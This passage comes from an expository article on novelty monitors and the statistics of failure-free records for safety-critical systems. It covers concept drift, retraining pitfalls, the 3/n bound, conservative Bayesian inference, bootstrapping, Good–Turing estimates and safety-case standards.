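This can delete the wrong cluster. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) points out that some normal patterns are frequent for a short time but rare overall, such as seasonal weather or a machine's periodic states. Suppose a heat pump spends 1% of the year defrosting, and a sensor fault also affects 1% of the data. Cluster size doesn't show which one to delete. If the program deletes the defrosting data, the monitor will raise a false alarm whenever the pump defrosts. A frequent fault may also survive the cleaning, as it can in ATHMoS.

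People can select the normal data instead, but they can exclude only faults they know about. Martínez Heras and Donati could choose a fault-free month as the normal period when they tested their detector on XMM-Newton's worn reaction wheel, because the flight control team had discovered the problem by then. Even careful labelling leaves errors. Kotowski and colleagues revised the labels in their satellite data several times, with help from detection programs, and still consider some mislabelling inevitable.

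### Simulated data and missing conditions

A new system has no history, so engineers may build its first record from simulations. NASA's engineers trained the rocket motor's monitor on 1,200 simulated firings. The simulated readings lacked the noise of real sensors, and the monitor was not effective on measured data.

The likely reason is that clean data produce boxes that are too narrow. Suppose a valve reads exactly 50% in every simulated run and the program adds a margin of half a percentage point, so the box runs from 49.5% to 50.5%. If the real sensor varies by one point either way, many of its normal readings fall outside.

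The engineers then added three sets of measured data. The monitor improved on real firings and did about as well as before on simulated ones, although the patent gives no error rates for either. The patent also suggests adding noise to the simulation or widening the boxes, which makes the record coarser.

Simulations can also add conditions that the real system has not yet met. This is useful because, as Hodge and colleagues point out, some conditions are too rare, expensive or dangerous to record. But the simulation has to be accurate in those conditions, and there may be no measurements to check it against.

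Other gaps appear when people use a system in a new way. Hodge and colleagues give the examples of an American car exported to Britain and a hospital robot that used to work with staff and now works with patients. Such a change may be safe, but the record contains no evidence about it.

### Drift and retraining

Normal behaviour drifts as parts wear, seasons pass and people use a system differently. A record that never changes will eventually cause constant false alarms, so operators retrain the monitor. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) describes two choices: whether to retrain at fixed intervals or only when a separate program detects drift, and whether to use all past data or only a recent window.

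Retraining on recent data can hide a slow failure. Suppose a pipe's pressure averages 100 bar and varies by up to 2 bar either way. A fault then raises the average by 1 bar at the start of each week. The monitor raises an alarm if a reading is more than 1 bar above the highest value in its record. One version of the monitor uses a fixed record from the month before the fault began, while the other rebuilds its record every week from the previous four weeks.

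| Week of the fault | Pressure readings | Alarm level, fixed record | Alarm level, rolling record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99–103 bar | 103 bar | 103 bar |
| 2 | 100–104 bar | 103 bar | 104 bar |
| 10 | 108–112 bar | 103 bar | 112 bar |
| 28 | 126–130 bar | 103 bar | 130 bar |

The fixed record triggers an alarm in the second week, but the rolling record never does because its alarm level rises as fast as the pressure. If the pipe can withstand only 130 bar, the pressure reaches that limit in week 28 without any warning from the rolling record.

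But the same rise could be harmless, for example if the plant is gradually increasing production. The fixed record would then cause false alarms every week from the second week on, while the rolling record would cause none. The readings are the same whether or not the rise is harmless, so the pressure data alone can't show which record is better.

A rolling record catches sudden changes, but perhaps only briefly. If the pressure jumps by 10 bar, the alarm sounds at once, but it stops a week later because the higher readings are then part of the record. ATHMoS, the German satellite monitor, avoids this by leaving high-priority detections out of its long-term record, but that doesn't help with a slow rise, which never triggers an alarm.

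Retraining only when a program detects drift has a similar weakness, because the program may classify a developing fault as drift and start retraining while the fault is developing. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* calls this problem "drift-anomaly ambiguity". While a system moves from one normal pattern to another, its data mix features of both and can look like a fault.

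*METANOIA* (2025) describes an intrusion detector that tries to learn only harmless changes. It gives each unusual item a suspicion score and retrains on new data only if some unusual items score below a threshold. These items probably reflect drift, and learning them should reduce false alarms. A sudden attack should score too high to count as drift, but one that develops in small enough steps could stay below the threshold each time, much as the pressure does in the example.

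### Changes to the monitored system

An update can immediately make a record out of date. Hodge and colleagues mention a program that calculates a temperature in Celsius when the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit. If an update introduced this error, an ordinary reading of 68 °F would appear as 20, and the monitor might flag every reading. That alarm would be useful, but it would be false if the update had deliberately changed the units everywhere and the record still held Fahrenheit values.

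A more dangerous kind of update changes which readings are safe without changing the readings themselves. Suppose engineers replace a robot's lithium-ion battery with a lithium iron phosphate one. Many batteries of the first type charge to 4.2 volts per cell, but the second type should typically stop at about 3.65 volts. If the charger keeps its old settings, the voltage still matches the record and the monitor raises no alarm. This is a concept shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), stays the same while the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), changes. A novelty monitor responds only to changes in the inputs, so it can't detect a pure concept shift.

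Further training of a neural network is also an update. If the monitor's record consists of the network's activations, training changes the values that the monitor compares, and engineers have to rebuild the record. Training can also make a separate monitor with its own sensors less effective.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this in a driving simulator. They saved five versions of a neural network as it learned to drive and ran each on 2,400 simulated trips. The safety monitor, which detected hazards rather than novelty, stayed the same throughout. It used a laser scanner to detect obstacles and braked if the car was too close to one to stop safely at its current speed.

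The researchers first recorded each trip without the monitor. If the car crashed, they replayed the trip and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before the crash. The table compares the two safest versions of the network, the second and the fifth.

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
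| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

With twice as many vehicles, the fifth version alone crashed 26% less often than the second, but 18% more often with the monitor switched on. Training had removed many of the hazards that the monitor handled well, and a larger share of those left were too hard for it. The combined system was also less safe in the other three traffic settings, although the difference was small in normal traffic.

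Developers who measured the monitor's success rate with the second version and assumed it still applied would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by 39%. Terrosi and colleagues therefore recommend testing the network and the monitor together after every change, which takes much more work than testing them separately.

Without the monitor, even the best version of the simulated car crashed about once every 3.4 km, which is far worse than any real product. The test also left out crashes that unnecessary braking might cause. Terrosi and colleagues present the results as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is.

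A novelty monitor could become less effective in a similar way. Suppose a robot fails 100 times a month, 80 times in unfamiliar surroundings and 20 times in familiar ones, and the monitor catches only the 80 failures in unfamiliar surroundings. Developers then train the robot in more varied surroundings, which cuts those 80 failures to 10. The robot now fails only 30 times a month, but the monitor catches a third of its failures instead of four fifths.

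### Correcting the record

The simplest remedy is to have a person review each novelty before it enters the record. This works well for events that recur. The 844 marked events in ESA's benchmark fall into 54 classes, so a monitor that stored each harmless class after one review could avoid most repeated false alarms. But if the reviewer approved "a reset" instead of "a reset that followed a command", the monitor would also accept resets that no command preceded, which are the dangerous ones.

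Review is less reliable for slow changes. In the pressure example, a reviewer who compared each week with the previous one would find a difference of 1 bar, well within normal variation, and might approve it every time. The reviewer also needs to see the original record.

Engineers can build this longer comparison into the monitor by keeping records of different ages. In week 10 of the fault, a monitor that compares average pressures would find the pressure 2.5 bar above the average of the previous four weeks, 9.1 bar above the average of the previous 52 weeks and 10 bar above the fixed record. The first difference never exceeds 2.5 bar, but the other two reveal the trend. The 52-week record would not help a monitor that used only the highest value, because that record also includes last week's readings.

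The CAA's researchers combined two kinds of record for a similar reason. Their "absolute" model compares a gearbox's vibration with that of the whole fleet, while their "trend" model first subtracts the median of the gearbox's own past readings. Healthy gearboxes differ so much that one could deteriorate noticeably and still resemble a healthy one elsewhere in the fleet, but the trend model can detect the change. Because the median adjusts gradually, a harmless step in the readings after maintenance eventually stops looking unusual. A step caused by a fault would also stop looking unusual in the trend model, but the absolute model may still flag it if the new level is unusual for the fleet.

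The absolute model can also help detect a defect that was present when the gearbox was assembled. Such a defect may cause no change over time, so the trend model has nothing to detect. But if the defect is common across the fleet, both models may classify it as normal.

After a major update, engineers may have to replace the whole record. Witulska and colleagues suggest suspending alarms after a lasting change and rebuilding the record from the new normal data. If engineers know about a change in advance, they can schedule the retraining. Suspending alarms prevents many false ones, but it leaves the system without a novelty monitor just when the update may have introduced a fault, and that fault could enter the new record. Fixed limits and other independent checks should stay on during the rebuild, and someone should inspect the new data before the monitor is retrained on them. If the record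 has to cover every season, rebuilding it will take a year.

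## What a failure-free record adds to a safety argument

How strongly a failure-free record supports a claim of future safety depends on how long the system has run, what engineers knew about it beforehand, and whether it will keep running in the same conditions.

### The 3/n bound

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

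(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 failure-free trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on what was known before the tests, so it need not be 95%.

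Each trial in a failure-free record has to be something like a whole trip, not a single stored state. A monitor that stores ten states a second collects 18,000 incident-free states in half an hour of driving, but the car did not have 18,000 independent chances to fail.

For systems that must be very safe, the bound falls far too slowly. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles. Automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse, according to a figure cited in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022). Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example from aviation, where the target is about one catastrophic failure per billion hours, or around 115,000 years. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, the chance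 that it will run for another n without failing is about one half. (An assessor who starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely gets (n + 1)/(2n + 1).)

The bound also applies only to the conditions of the trials. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict safety in winter, and point out that a single test vehicle can't sample every region where a future fleet will operate.

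### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually have evidence about a system besides its failure-free record, such as an analysis of its design or checks of its code. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the test results. It starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the tests, and updates the prior as results arrive.

Assessors can rarely justify a complete prior. They may have good grounds for being 95% confident that a program has no dangerous faults, but none for saying how bad the faults would be if it had any. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the part of the prior they can justify and fills in the rest in whatever way gives the worst prediction.

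Strigini and Povyakalo, in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, developed the version described here. Let P be the prior probability that the system has no dangerous faults. After n failure-free trials, the chance of m more is at least

the smallest value, over all failure probabilities q, of [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ].

Suppose the initial probability P that a system is fault-free is 95%, and the system then runs for 10,000 hours without failing. For the next 100,000 hours, the worst case is a faulty system that fails about once every 40,000 hours. A system with a much higher failure rate would probably have failed already, and one with a much lower rate would be less likely to fail later. A system with the worst-case rate has a 78% chance of running for 10,000 hours without failing, so the failure-free record raises the probability that the system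 is fault-free only from 95% to 96.1%. The chance of no failure in the next 100,000 hours is then at least 96.4%.

Most of that confidence was there before the tests began. Bishop and colleagues calculate how much prior confidence an assessor needs:

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior needed for 90% confidence | Prior needed for 95% confidence | Prior needed for 99% confidence |
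|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |

A failure-free record adds a lot to a safety argument about a short future period. An assessor who starts with even odds that the system is fault-free can reach 95% confidence that it will keep running without failure, but only for a fifth as long as it already has.

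The method is hard to apply to a neural network. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states that nobody can expect an automated car's software to be free of faults. Bishop and colleagues agree for cars on public roads, but they think a high prior could be plausible for a simple safety function, such as braking for a fixed obstacle, on a vehicle in a mine or factory.

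An assessor can instead claim that the failure rate is probably below some small value, but the predicted rate then never falls below that value. If the assessor starts with a bound of one failure in 1,000 trials, the prediction is still no lower than that after a billion successful trials, unless other evidence supports a smaller bound.

### Bootstrapping from one period to the next

Bootstrapping divides a long period of operation into shorter ones, so that each failure-free period supports the next. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate it with a system that needs assurance for 10⁹ hours over the life of its fleet. Only a few copies are in service in the first year, so they may run for 10⁵ hours in total. With the tenfold multiplier from the previous example, 10⁴ hours of testing are enough to support that year. If nothing fails, the first year's operation supports the second, and so on.

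A growing fleet uses up this confidence faster. Bishop and colleagues take a case in which past operation supports five times as much future operation. With a fixed number of vehicles, two failure-free months support the next ten. If new vehicles enter service at a constant rate, the supported period in calendar time is

(√(5 + 1) − 1) × past time ≈ 1.45 × past time,

so one year supports about a year and a half. If the manufacturer quadruples production after five years, the supported period drops at once from 7.2 years to 4.5. A company can therefore limit its risk by controlling how fast the fleet grows.

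All of this assumes that nothing has failed. In the simplest version of the method, one accident caused by the system proves that it wasn't fault-free, and all confidence disappears. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a version that allows for occasional errors. Their example is a monitor in an automated car that decides whether to intervene, so it can raise a false alarm or miss a danger.

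The assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor meets a strict target, and enough error-free decisions raise this to the required 95%. Then the monitor makes one error. If the log records only that an error occurred, further error-free decisions eventually restore the lost confidence. If the log also records that the error was a false alarm, confidence can drop to zero and stay there. The assessor has set a minimum only for the total error rate, so under the most pessimistic prior, every error a good monitor makes may be a miss, and one false alarm would then show that the monitor isn't good.

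The less detailed log leads to a more reassuring conclusion, which Salako and Muhammad consider dangerous. Confidence can also recover with the detailed log if the assessor can justify a separate minimum rate for each type of error.

### Koopman's objection

Phil Koopman, an engineer who writes about the safety of automated vehicles, objects that bootstrapping exposes the public to a system nobody has shown to be safe. *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), which summarizes this position, lists three bootstrapping schemes: accumulating miles, phased deployment and "probably perfect" arguments. It concludes that "safety testing" without a driver is unsafe and that bootstrapping won't fix this.

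Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the criticism applies to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and experience. They say Koopman accepts the method when it starts from justified prior confidence. They concede that early users bear more risk, because the early evidence supports only a short failure-free period. They consider this ethically sound as long as the risk is tolerable from the start and operators use later experience to reduce it.

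The reply works for a conventional program that engineers can analyse thoroughly. It is much weaker for a car driven by a neural network, because Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an analysis infeasible for machine learning. The agreement may also be narrower than they suggest, since a "probably perfect" argument rests on prior confidence, and the 2022 summary also rejects arguments that do.

Koopman's *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* raises a further objection that applies even if the prior is sound: every software update, equipment change or expansion into a new area can make past miles less predictive of future safety.

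### Checking that the future resembles the past

A novelty monitor can test part of this assumption while the system runs. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) comes close to this idea, arguing that "surprise-free operation under strict monitoring" should increase confidence in a system. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes collecting data from vehicles in use and updating both the assumed operating conditions and the tests to match.

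Neither work bases its argument on a novelty monitor, so what follows is an inference. Suppose 3,000 trips without a failure produced the record. While new trips stay within that record, engineers have some reason to keep applying the 0.1% bound. When the monitor flags a state as novel, they know that the bound doesn't cover it, and the system can switch to a fallback. Without the monitor, they would have to assume that the conditions hadn't changed.

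The monitor doesn't respond when familiar situations become more or less common. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 trips were on icy roads. Ice is then familiar, but 30 failure-free trips support an upper bound of only about 10% on the failure rate there, which is much weaker than the bound for all trips. If 30% of winter trips are on icy roads, failures on ice could affect up to 3% of winter trips, or 30 times the original bound, without triggering a novelty alarm.

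Engineers should therefore also count how often each familiar situation occurs. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates a separate failure probability for each situation, so a bound for dry roads doesn't hide a lack of evidence about ice.

### How much remains unseen

The record can also provide an estimate of how often new situations will occur. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, and it also bears Alan Turing's name:

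probability that the next observation is new ≈ (number of situations seen exactly once) / (total number of observations).

If 10,000 observations include 120 situations that each occurred once, about 1.2% of the next observations will be new. If we remove each observation in turn and check whether the other 9,999 contain the same situation, we find no match for 120 of the 10,000.

According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the average squared error of this estimate is at most about 0.62/n for n observations. With 10,000 observations, that bound corresponds to a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points.

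The estimate assumes independent observations, so it can be far too low when computed from raw sensor logs. Suppose a car logs its situation once a second and every situation lasts at least two seconds. No situation then appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero, however many situations remain unseen. Engineers can reduce this problem by counting each encounter once. The estimate also depends on how finely they divide situations, because finer divisions produce more situations that occur only once.

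A situation seen only once is also poorly tested. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to situations with too few observations to support reliable performance, and uses it to help decide when a machine-learning system should decline to answer.

The Good–Turing estimate also suggests a way to check whether conditions have changed, though this too is an inference. If conditions stay the same and the record stays fixed, about 12 of the next 1,000 independent observations should be new. If reviewers of the alarms confirm 50 new ones instead, conditions have probably changed, and engineers should stop relying on the old failure bound.

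More testing reduces the share of trips that involve situations not yet seen, but perhaps very slowly. Suppose 100 kinds of rare situation each occur on one trip in 10,000, another 1,000 kinds each occur on one trip in 100,000, and another 10,000 kinds each occur on one trip in a million. Each group accounts for about 1% of trips.

| Trips so far | Chance that the next trip brings an unseen rare situation |
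|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4% |

The first tenfold increase in driving cuts the chance of encountering something new by less than half. If there are even rarer groups, the chance stays higher for longer. Fixing problems one at a time also becomes less effective, since removing the 100 most common kinds would eliminate only a third of these encounters. Koopman's hypothetical example of a rare case is a child on a sled in a crosswalk.

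### Where the remaining risk lies

The total risk per trip has three parts: failure in familiar states, undetected novelty that leads to failure, and detected novelty in which the fallback fails. If u is the chance of a novelty, this gives

risk = (1 − u)·a + u·m·b + u·(1 − m)·c,

where a is the failure rate in familiar states, m the share of novelties that the monitor misses, b the failure rate after a missed novelty and c the failure rate of the fallback.

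Suppose a system has completed 10,000 trips without a failure, so a is at most about 0.03%. Suppose also that the Good–Turing estimate of u is 1.2%, that 10% of missed novelties lead to failure, and that the fallback fails 1% of the time. The table also includes a later stage, after 100,000 failure-free trips, when u has fallen only to 0.8% because so many rare situations remain.

| Stage | Failures in familiar states, per million trips | Failures after missed novelty | Failures of the fallback | Total |
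|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 trips, no monitor | 296 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,496 |
| 10,000 trips, monitor misses 20% | 296 | 240 | 96 | 632 |
| 100,000 trips, monitor misses 20% | 30 | 160 | 64 | 254 |
| 100,000 trips, monitor misses 5% | 30 | 40 | 76 | 146 |

Without a monitor, novelty causes most of the risk. Adding one after 10,000 trips cuts the total risk by more than half, and familiar states then account for the largest share of what remains. After 100,000 trips, missed novelty is again the largest source of risk, so a better monitor would help more than further driving in familiar conditions. Once the monitor misses only 5% of novelties, the fallback becomes the weakest part of the system.

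The first column is an upper bound calculated from failure-free trips. The other columns depend on assumptions that are much harder to test. Engineers could support the 1% figure for the fallback with 300 failure-free activations, but those would have to occur in conditions like the ones that trigger real alarms. Engineers can measure the share of missed novelties only for novelties they thought to try.

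False alarms also add to the risk. If the monitor needlessly activates the fallback on 1% of familiar trips, and the fallback fails as often as before, this adds about 99 failures per million trips.

The whole calculation may also be wrong, for example because the analysis overlooked a hazard. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, take a claimed accident probability of 10⁻⁹ that has a 99% chance of being correct. If the claim is wrong, the probability could be as high as 10⁻³. The upper bound is then

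0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

about 10,000 times the claimed value. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance of error, so proving an even lower value for the main claim would barely change the result. Accident-free operation improves it slowly. With 80% confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁵, it takes 1,000 accident-free missions to justify a bound of 10⁻⁴.

Strigini recommends preparing a backup claim that would still hold if the main one failed. In the example above, a backup bound of 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻³ would reduce the total to about 10⁻⁷. A novelty monitor with a well-tested fallback might support such a claim, but only if the mistake in the main argument didn't also affect the monitor.

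### Monitors in safety cases and standards

Developers of critical systems usually present evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Hodge and colleagues argue that the safety case for an autonomous system must include evidence both that it was developed properly and that it will stay safe throughout its service life. Safety claims hold only within the conditions the system was designed for, and out-of-distribution detection helps show when the system has left those conditions. Their review also describes such detection as a possible acceptance test during development.

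Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that the safety case include separate arguments for the monitor and for the response it triggers, because both add complexity and can introduce new hazards.

Standards differ in how they treat failure-free operation. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends statistical testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard's method for judging pre-developed software from failure-free operation is in an informative, non-binding annex. Western aviation regulators require good development practice for software rather than a statistical demonstration, according to Bishop and colleagues, while Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both.

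Salako and Muhammad describe several complementary standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but can't handle a situation safely, so it is more relevant to novelty. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to AI, and UL 4600 provides a structure for examining the evidence behind an autonomous vehicle's safety claims.

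UL 4600 also has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that should stay at least one metre from pedestrians. Frequent violations suggest a problem with the car or the safety case, even if nobody is hurt. The rate of confirmed novelties could serve as another indicator, with the Good–Turing estimate as its expected value, although this is an inference and not a requirement of the standard.

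In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) urge policymakers to encourage or require external monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms, especially in high-risk applications. They also call for AI-based checkers that are "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". It would be hard to show that a novelty monitor that uses a neural network meets that standard, because nobody can test it on situations nobody has foreseen.
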